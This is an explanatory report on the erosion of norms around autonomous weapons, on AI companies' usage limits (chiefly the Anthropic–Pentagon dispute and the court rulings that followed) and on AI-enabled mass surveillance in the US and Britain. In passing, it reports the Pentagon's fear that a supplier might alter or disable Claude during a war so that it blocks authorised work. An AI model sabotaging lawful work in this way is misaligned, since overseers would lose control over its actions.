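The most immediate argument for autonomy is that it lets drones work despite jamming. A drone that needs a radio link is useless where the enemy can cut it, and an army that refuses autonomous terminal guidance will lose more drones and probably more soldiers. The older argument is that people react too slowly. Nobody expects a sailor to aim by hand at a missile seconds from the ship, and swarms of cheap drones create the same problem on land. Automation would also let one operator manage many drones, which appeals to a country like Ukraine that is short of troops.

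The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel neither fear nor a wish for revenge. An incident in 1988 gives his argument some support. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing.

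Russian and Ukrainian crews also avoid jamming without autonomy, by flying drones on fibre-optic cables, although these limit range and can snag. The hit rates that Bondar reports are for targets that a person had already picked, so they do not measure how often software would pick correctly. Picking correctly is much harder with people than with tanks, because a fighter may dress like a farmer, and a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

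Critics also object that nobody may be answerable when such a weapon kills the wrong person, since the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer never knew the circumstances. Defenders reply that a commander is responsible for launching any weapon whose effects he cannot predict. This argument covers reckless use but applies less well when a tested weapon fails in a way nobody expected. A software fault can also cause the same mistake in every drone that runs the program, whereas soldiers make different mistakes.

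Much of this disagreement would shrink if governments considered different kinds of target separately. The arguments for autonomy are strongest when the targets are missiles, drones and armoured vehicles away from civilians, and weakest when they are individual people in towns. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest. Considering targets separately would not resolve the moral objection to any machine deciding to kill, and neither would better software.

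### The eight signs applied

The table scores the rule that a person should decide whom or what a weapon attacks. It compares the end of 2023, just after the General Assembly's first committee vote on autonomous weapons, with early December 2026. "Partial" and "clear" mean the same as in the table on chemical weapons.

| Sign | End of 2023 | December 2026 | Change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
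| 1. Justification replaces denial | Absent | Absent | None | Low |
| 2. Exceptions and redefinition | Partial | Partial | Little | Medium |
| 3. More frequent and wider use | Partial | Partial | Probably worse | Low |
| 4. Weaker reaction by others | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be compared | Low |
| 5. Legal retreat | Absent | Partial | Worse | Medium |
| 6. Preparation for routine use | Partial | Clear | Worse | High |
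| 7. Loss of guardians | Absent | Partial | Worse | Medium |
| 8. Softer opinion | Absent | Unknown | Cannot be compared | Low |

On sign 1, officials have long defended autonomy in general. In January 2023 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". But no government appears to have said that one of its weapons autonomously selected and killed a person, and defended the killing. Confidence is low because little is known about actual use.

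The disputed definitions are examples of sign 2, as is Bessent's phrase "major military actions". But most of them date from the drafting of a possible rule, so they are weak evidence that anyone is narrowing an accepted rule.

Sign 3 has probably worsened, because reports of attacks in which a machine selected the target now concern Russia as well as Ukraine, and terminal guidance has spread quickly. Ukraine publishes totals for tear gas use, but nobody publishes a comparable count of autonomous attacks.

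Sign 4 concerns reactions to violations, so it can be judged only when a violation is known. The UN panel on Libya said that delivering the Kargu-2 broke the arms embargo, but it did not treat the weapon's autonomy as an offence. Support in the General Assembly has held steady, with 164 votes in committee in 2023 and 163 in 2026 for a more demanding text. Those votes show what governments say about future rules, but little about how they would respond to a confirmed killing by an autonomous weapon.

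There is no treaty for states to leave, so the main evidence for sign 5 is that the United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2026. Differences between the two texts may explain part of the reversal.

The evidence for sign 6 is much better. Ukraine created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November requires the services to create career fields for robotics and sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander.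 If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate his existing authority, according to the memo (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Despite the command's name, the mission Vincent quotes is about building large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and does not mention letting them choose targets. We can therefore be confident that armies are preparing to use highly automated drones routinely, but less confident that they expect to remove people from the choice of target.

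The evidence for sign 7 is also American. In 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force and cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing by about half. These people dealt with every kind of weapon and were removed for reasons other than autonomous weapons, but a policy that depends on legal review and realistic testing is weaker without them. Some AI companies have acted as a different kind of guardian by refusing certain weapons work.

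Public opposition to autonomous weapons has not visibly softened. Ipsos found 61 per cent of people across 26 countries opposed in 2018 and 62 per cent across 28 countries in 2020. In October 2026 a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, as Løvold reports. That question is too different from the Ipsos one to extend the earlier series, and "control" is easy to support. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he told them that the weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were building them. In surveys on nuclear weapons, too, a large enough benefit overcame a real aversion.

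### Erosion, or a norm that never set

Four signs have worsened over about three years. Two of them concern conduct, and the evidence comes from several sources. This is enough to suspect erosion under the rule of thumb for reading the signs. But the rule assumes that a norm once existed, and the same four changes would appear if armies were adopting a new technology that no norm had ever restrained.

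The second description fits better. Governments have planned, funded and advertised autonomous weapons throughout the period when a taboo could have formed. Air defences and the Harpy were in service decades before campaigners proposed meaningful human control. No government is known to have abandoned a useful autonomous weapon because it thought the weapon was wrong. This judgement would have to change if archives later showed officers rejecting such weapons for that reason, as they show American officials recoiling from nuclear weapons.

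Two narrower things may be eroding. One is American support for international rules, which has fallen since 2023. The other is an older and more general expectation that a person decides whom to kill, which even Trump and Xi felt they should endorse. The targeting systems used in Gaza and Iran seem to threaten that expectation more than autonomous drones have so far, because they keep a person in place but reduce what that person does. If Bode and Huelss are right, armies are already establishing their own norm that a quick human approval is enough. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, when the experts will still have more than a year left for drafting.

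## AI companies' limits on weapons and surveillance work

No treaty specifically limits lethal autonomous weapons, so some of the clearest written limits on them have come from the companies that make AI. A company can publish a pledge, set a usage policy customers must accept, or negotiate limits in a contract. It can withdraw a pledge or rewrite a policy at any time. Several large American developers have loosened their limits on military work since 2018, and one that refused to loosen them further lost the Pentagon as a customer.

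### Pledges and what became of them

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The surveillance pledge depended on norms that others had agreed on, so it ruled out little where none existed.

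On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024. The new policy still forbade customers to "develop or use weapons", but armies could now be customers. OpenAI said it made the change to allow work such as cybersecurity. In December 2024 it agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve defences against drones. Meta had made an exception to its own ban on military use in November 2024, for American national security agencies.

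IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on their face recognition work all within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

| Company | Announcement in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped selling "general purpose" face recognition | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Paused police use of its Rekognition software for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
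| Microsoft | Refused to sell to US police until a national law existed | Added a ban on such police use to the terms of its OpenAI cloud service in 2024 |

IBM maintained that the British system was not for mass surveillance and so did not break the company's promise. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon said that nothing disclosed violated its pause, because the software does much besides comparing faces. These limits have lasted better than the military ones, perhaps because they cost the companies less. Police forces could still buy face recognition from specialised suppliers.

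### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article in Business Law Today (2026), describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a return to the tensions over Maven. This time the company was already deeply integrated into the military's systems. Much of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

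Anthropic's terms for defence customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use the company's model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

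Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet operate reliably in combat without human supervision, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". American law restricts spying on citizens, for example, but lets the military analyse data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to analyse such data on Americans, including location and web records.

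The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither of the things Anthropic feared, but it rejected a supplier's limit on lawful use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

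Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, was also worried about its dependence on Claude, which had until recently been the only AI model cleared for classified settings. He told Fortune (2026) that realising this was "a whoa moment" for the department's leaders. Michael later declared in court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a senior official also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

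The first complaint has some force, because no commander would want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. But the call would have been a way to get permission for something otherwise banned. The second complaint is weaker, because Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation its executive asked about, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

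### The ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

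Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began a day later.

The government's conduct over the following weeks was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, the Justice Department also told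 the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. This made the ban much narrower than the one Hegseth had announced.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

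The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supplies in wartime, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

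The judges were partly worried about different stages of the model's use. A model the Pentagon has installed doesn't change, but Anthropic trains the next version and could change how it behaves. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, though tests can miss subtle changes. Any supplier poses that risk, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. The government's remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which the appeals court was more willing than Lin to accept.

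Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are acceptable. Lin had written in March that this was a public policy question and not one for her to answer.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to agree, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. Until the full court or the Pentagon changes the designation, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in California.

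### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it also banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published barred the Pentagon from letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Since the Pentagon's directive does not ban such weapons, this clause added little to what the department already required. OpenAI said the contract fixed those policies as they stood at signing, which would prevent the Pentagon from loosening the clause by rewriting the directive. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in March against intentional surveillance of Americans.

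Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. But OpenAI planned to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared employees involved. Anthropic's two limits existed only on paper, since the company could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor stop it. OpenAI may therefore have had stronger enforcement, though Anthropic clearly had stronger wording.

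Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses of its AI. Google reportedly agreed to much the same terms for classified work in April, less than eight years after its pledge on weapons.

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved Maven to other models (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

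### Who should set the limits

The government argues on democratic grounds that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. It also argues that an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that might object to a lawful order. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin's California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

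Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. So the democratic argument supports ending the contract, which nobody contested, much better than it supports the ban on doing business with contractors. The argument is also complicated because a "lawful" practice is not always one that elected representatives have considered and approved. Congress has passed no general law on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote its own directive on them.

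Suppliers can reply that nobody has to sell a product for a use they think is wrong. Civil liberties groups went further in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), arguing that the First Amendment protects both Anthropic's safeguards and what the company says about them.

A supplier may also know better than a general how its model fails. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges, who ruled for the Pentagon, took this as grounds for distrusting the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason for keeping the model away from decisions to kill. Still, the Pentagon knows its own operations better than Anthropic does and can run its own tests,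 so a supplier's warning should not automatically settle the matter.

A company's refusal may change little if a competitor accepts the work. Maven continued without Google, and the Pentagon replaced Claude during a busy year. Still, Anthropic's refusal brought a private negotiation into the open and probably made it harder for OpenAI to sign without limits of its own. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A refusal has much more force when several suppliers make it together, but by 2026 the Pentagon had enough willing suppliers to do without Anthropic.

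### Signs 7 and 2

These events are fairly good evidence of sign 7, the loss of guardians. Google and OpenAI dropped limits they had set, and the government removed Anthropic for keeping its own. Hegseth's January order matters more than any one company's departure because it bars officials from signing contracts that would let a supplier act as a guardian. Google's employees have also lost influence. Their protest ended the company's work on Maven in 2018, but in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel.

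AI companies were never very reliable protectors of weapons taboos, because they need customers, investors and the goodwill of the government that regulates them. Kutz placed his hopes in professionals partly insulated from politics. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and arms manufacturers had never made one like it. The end of such pledges is a real loss, though they were a recent and partial safeguard.

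Sign 2, exceptions and redefinition, is clearest in the companies' wording. OpenAI went from excluding armies to excluding weapons, and then to allowing all lawful purposes with some exceptions. IBM's promise depended on the phrase "general purpose". The Pentagon's conduct is harder to score because it never accepted Anthropic's two limits as rules for itself. If it analysed purchased data on millions of Americans and denied that this was mass surveillance, it would be narrowing the definition of mass surveillance. Its reported interest in such data is a reason to watch for this narrowing, but not evidence that it has happened.

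Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was also partly practical. Amodei said some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". A better model could remove that part of the objection, but someone who held a taboo on such weapons would still refuse.

This evidence does not measure a norm among states, because a usage policy is a company's rule for its customers, and a company may adopt or drop one to please its staff, win a contract or avoid a lawsuit. Nearly all the evidence is also American. Governments in the European Union have not settled the question by law either, since the AI Act, the union's main AI law, does not cover defence.

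## AI-enabled mass surveillance

The term "mass surveillance" clearly carries a stigma, though the practice itself may not. Few governments admit to mass surveillance, because the term implies wrongdoing. When Anthropic tried to prevent its models from being used for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such surveillance. But many governments scan millions of faces or store millions of messages, and they publicly defend these practices with statistics.

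### What AI changes

Watching everybody used to take too many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers for a population of 16 million, and it still had to choose whom to follow. Computers later made it cheap to store phone records and video, but people still had to review them. AI removes much of that work.

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers called a template. It compares the template with those of people on a watchlist, gives each pair a similarity score, and alerts an operator if a score passes a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people who are on the watchlist. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) describes two six-hour police operations in the English city of Peterborough, which scanned 56,534 faces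 against lists of 579 and 577 people. That comes to nearly 33 million comparisons, which would take a person more than a year at one per second without sleeping.

Tax offices, hospitals and number-plate cameras each collect a little information about a person. Software can combine their records into a profile by matching names, addresses and faces, without anyone having to request a file. Language models can also read, translate and summarise messages, whereas older systems mostly searched for keywords and analysts had to do the reading.

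Surveillance agencies used to have too few staff to watch most people, which gave people some protection even where the law gave them none. An agency that could follow only a few thousand people needed some reason to pick each of them. Once AI lets an agency watch one more person with almost no extra work, only a rule will stop the agency from doing so.

### The rule and its exceptions

The main worldwide treaty rule protecting privacy is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966. It prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Most states belong to the Covenant, but China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. The words "arbitrary" and "unlawful" leave governments a lot of room for surveillance, because a government can pass a law allowing it and argue that it has good reasons.

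In December 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy in the digital age without a vote. Brazil and Germany proposed it after reports that American intelligence had spied on their leaders. The resolution expressed deep concern about mass surveillance but did not call it unlawful in itself. The Assembly has adopted several later versions. In 2014 the UN human rights office went further, arguing that the mere existence of a mass surveillance programme interferes with privacy and that the government therefore has to justify it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk had broken the law because its safeguards were too weak, but the court accepted that states may intercept in bulk.

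The European Union has come closest to a prohibition. Article 5 of its AI Act, in effect since February 2025, bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which a person's behaviour in one part of life leads to unfair treatment in another. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

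- searching for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years

A court or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency approval can come up to 24 hours later. Searching recorded footage is not banned, and the Act does not apply to national security. In 2025 Hungary passed a law against Pride marches that also let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this broke the Act. That depends partly on whether police identify marchers live or from recordings.

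Some bans are local. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen American cities followed. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022, when violent crime was rising. More recently, residents of many places have turned against Flock's number-plate cameras. The head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying them, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news. Police in Plymouth unplugged theirs after the council voted to end the contract, according to a later issue, *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

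All this amounts to a norm but not a taboo. American officials recoiled from Samuel Cohen's nuclear device without discussing its merits, whereas ministers and judges constantly discuss the merits of surveillance. They agree that a government needs a law, a good reason and some oversight before it watches large numbers of people. The narrower rule that a government should not use surveillance to punish lawful political activity is closer to a taboo, at least in democracies, and officials accused of breaking it usually deny doing so.

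### Bulk collection and Section 702

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications and phone records without the usual court orders. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of the programme as legal and prepared to resign, so Bush changed it. The collection of phone records continued, and from 2006 a secret court approved it under a law that let investigators obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism inquiry. The government's lawyers argued that everybody's phone records were relevant because a few might turn out to matter. They interpreted "relevant" about as broadly as other lawyers were interpreting "imminent" to justify drone strikes.

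In March 2013, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists documents showing that it did. The government then defended the data collection openly, as it had come to defend drone strikes after years of partial secrecy.

A federal oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's argument that the records were "relevant" to such investigations. Congress ended the bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which OpenODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Reports 2013–2024* lists as a milestone in American surveillance law. Phone companies then kept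 the records, and the NSA had to request those connected with a particular person or number.

The repair was partial because a larger programme survived. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The agencies also obtain whatever Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search the results for Americans' communications without a warrant. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), up from about 94,000 in 2015.

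Supporters cite the intelligence the programme produces. The House intelligence committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) says it contributes to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. That is a strong argument for watching foreign targets, but it has little bearing on the main dispute, which is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans. In February 2025 a district court became the first to require one for some searches, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. The decision is on appeal.

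The FBI has already cut these searches. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official summary, gives 119,383 for 2022, 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. The bureau tightened its internal procedures during this period, and Congress wrote them into law in 2024. The 94 per cent drop over three years suggests many of the earlier searches were unnecessary. But FBI officials still approve the remaining searches themselves, and in October 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Ron Wyden demanded the release of a secret ruling by the surveillance court.

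Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 when Congress failed to renew it. Collection continued because court approvals stay in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target.

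Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to renew Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". In a letter of 12 November, more than 25 civil liberties groups objected to the plan and asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that would otherwise require a court order. Congress had not settled the matter by early December.

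### Live face recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police first tested live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in ordinary operations since 2020, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Officers usually park a van with cameras in a busy place, and the software compares passing faces with a watchlist. An officer checks each alert before anyone approaches the person. The system deletes the facial template of anyone who does not match.

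The table includes figures from several police forces. The Met published its annual count in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) covers the fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) covers a trial by the railway police.

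| Operation | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 10 | Metropolitan Police |
| Met, calendar year 2025 | over 3.5 million | 1,010 | 12, by the Met's count | South East Londoner |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | not given | SC Media |
| Peterborough, two days in 2026 | 56,534 | not given | 1 of 10 alerts unconfirmed | McMillan |
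| London railway police trial | over 500,000 | none | 1 | Liang |

The Met calls its error rate exceptionally low, with false alerts for 0.0003 per cent of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to someone the system has flagged. Ten false alerts against 962 arrests suggest that this share is at most about 1 per cent, which is still good. The Peterborough figure is worse, but ten alerts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

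The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged were black. About one in seven Londoners is black. This does not prove that the software is biased, because the number of people flagged is small and the Met often sends its vans to districts with more black residents. The Met also cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory that found balanced results at the settings it uses. Even fair software would expose some groups to more errors if police scanned them more often.

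The permitted purpose has widened. In an earlier release, the Metropolitan Police counted 540 arrests for offences "ranging from shoplifting to rape". Shoplifting would not be serious enough to qualify for the EU's exceptions. The watchlists also include people who are not wanted but have to obey court orders. In July 2025 cameras in Lewisham picked out a convicted stalker whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history. Officers found a private browser on his phone, and he went to prison for 20 months. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing new, although courts had already placed them under restrictions. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, a submission to the government, the civil liberties group Liberty also objects to putting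 children on watchlists.

The equipment has become more permanent too. Police in Croydon used vans first and fixed cameras later, and the Met planned to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026.

Parliament never passed a law specifically on live facial recognition by police. Police relied on their general powers, data protection law and policies they wrote themselves. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Metropolitan Police's current policy, from September 2024, allows three uses: at crime hotspots, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear.

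Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged that policy in court. In February 2024 the system had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The High Court of Justice dismissed the case in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges found that the policy constrained officers enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They did not decide whether the scanning was disproportionate, because the claimants had not argued that it was. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses that this narrow challenge left many questions open.

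The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said after the ruling that live facial recognition was "not secret surveillance", since signs tell people about it (the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). He also argued that the police must keep up with criminals who use new technology. Big Brother Watch (2025) calls the cameras "a mass surveillance tool". Both descriptions seem fair, because the police look for particular people for stated reasons but check everyone who walks past to find them. People who have to use that street can't avoid the check, even if they see the sign.

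In November 2026 the government announced a law on police face recognition and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says officers should use live face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. It also credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5 per cent fall in crime from the year before, but gives no figure for a comparable district without cameras. The announcement followed an £11 million investment to triple the number of face recognition vans.

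### Face recognition in American immigration enforcement

For years, American border officers have used facial recognition to compare travellers with their passport photographs. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adapted this technology for a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which agents use on the street. That July, Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) criticised the change.

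Moving the software from the airport to the street makes errors more likely. At a departure gate, a traveller stands still in good light, and the software may have to search only a few hundred passengers' faces. The news site 404 Media reported that Mobile Fortify could search some 200 million images. Suppose the chance of a false match in any single comparison were one in ten million. A search of 300 faces would then produce a false match about once in 33,000 attempts, while each search of 200 million would produce about 20. Real systems limit false matches by using higher thresholds, but this makes them miss more true matches.

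The Department of Homeland Security, to which ICE belongs, has described the app as a lawful tool with a deliberately high threshold for a match. It argues that agents must enforce immigration law against people who may carry false papers or none. A correct match can also clear a citizen quickly. Critics reply that people on the street cannot refuse. According to an internal document obtained by 404 Media, agents need not offer people the chance to decline, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

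Early in 2026 the government sent thousands of agents to Minnesota. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) cites the city of Minneapolis's estimate of 4,000 arrests and argues that Mobile Fortify played an integral part. No public figures show how many of the arrests began with a scan. In June ICE was planning to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026).

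ICE has also linked its records to those of other agencies. In 2025 it gained access to the personal data of the 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They had given their details to get medical care. By October 2026 the agency was using 12 AI applications and connecting the databases of its investigation and deportation branches (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*). Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 after the Watergate scandal to stop agencies from freely reusing personal data for new purposes, but the act has broad exceptions.

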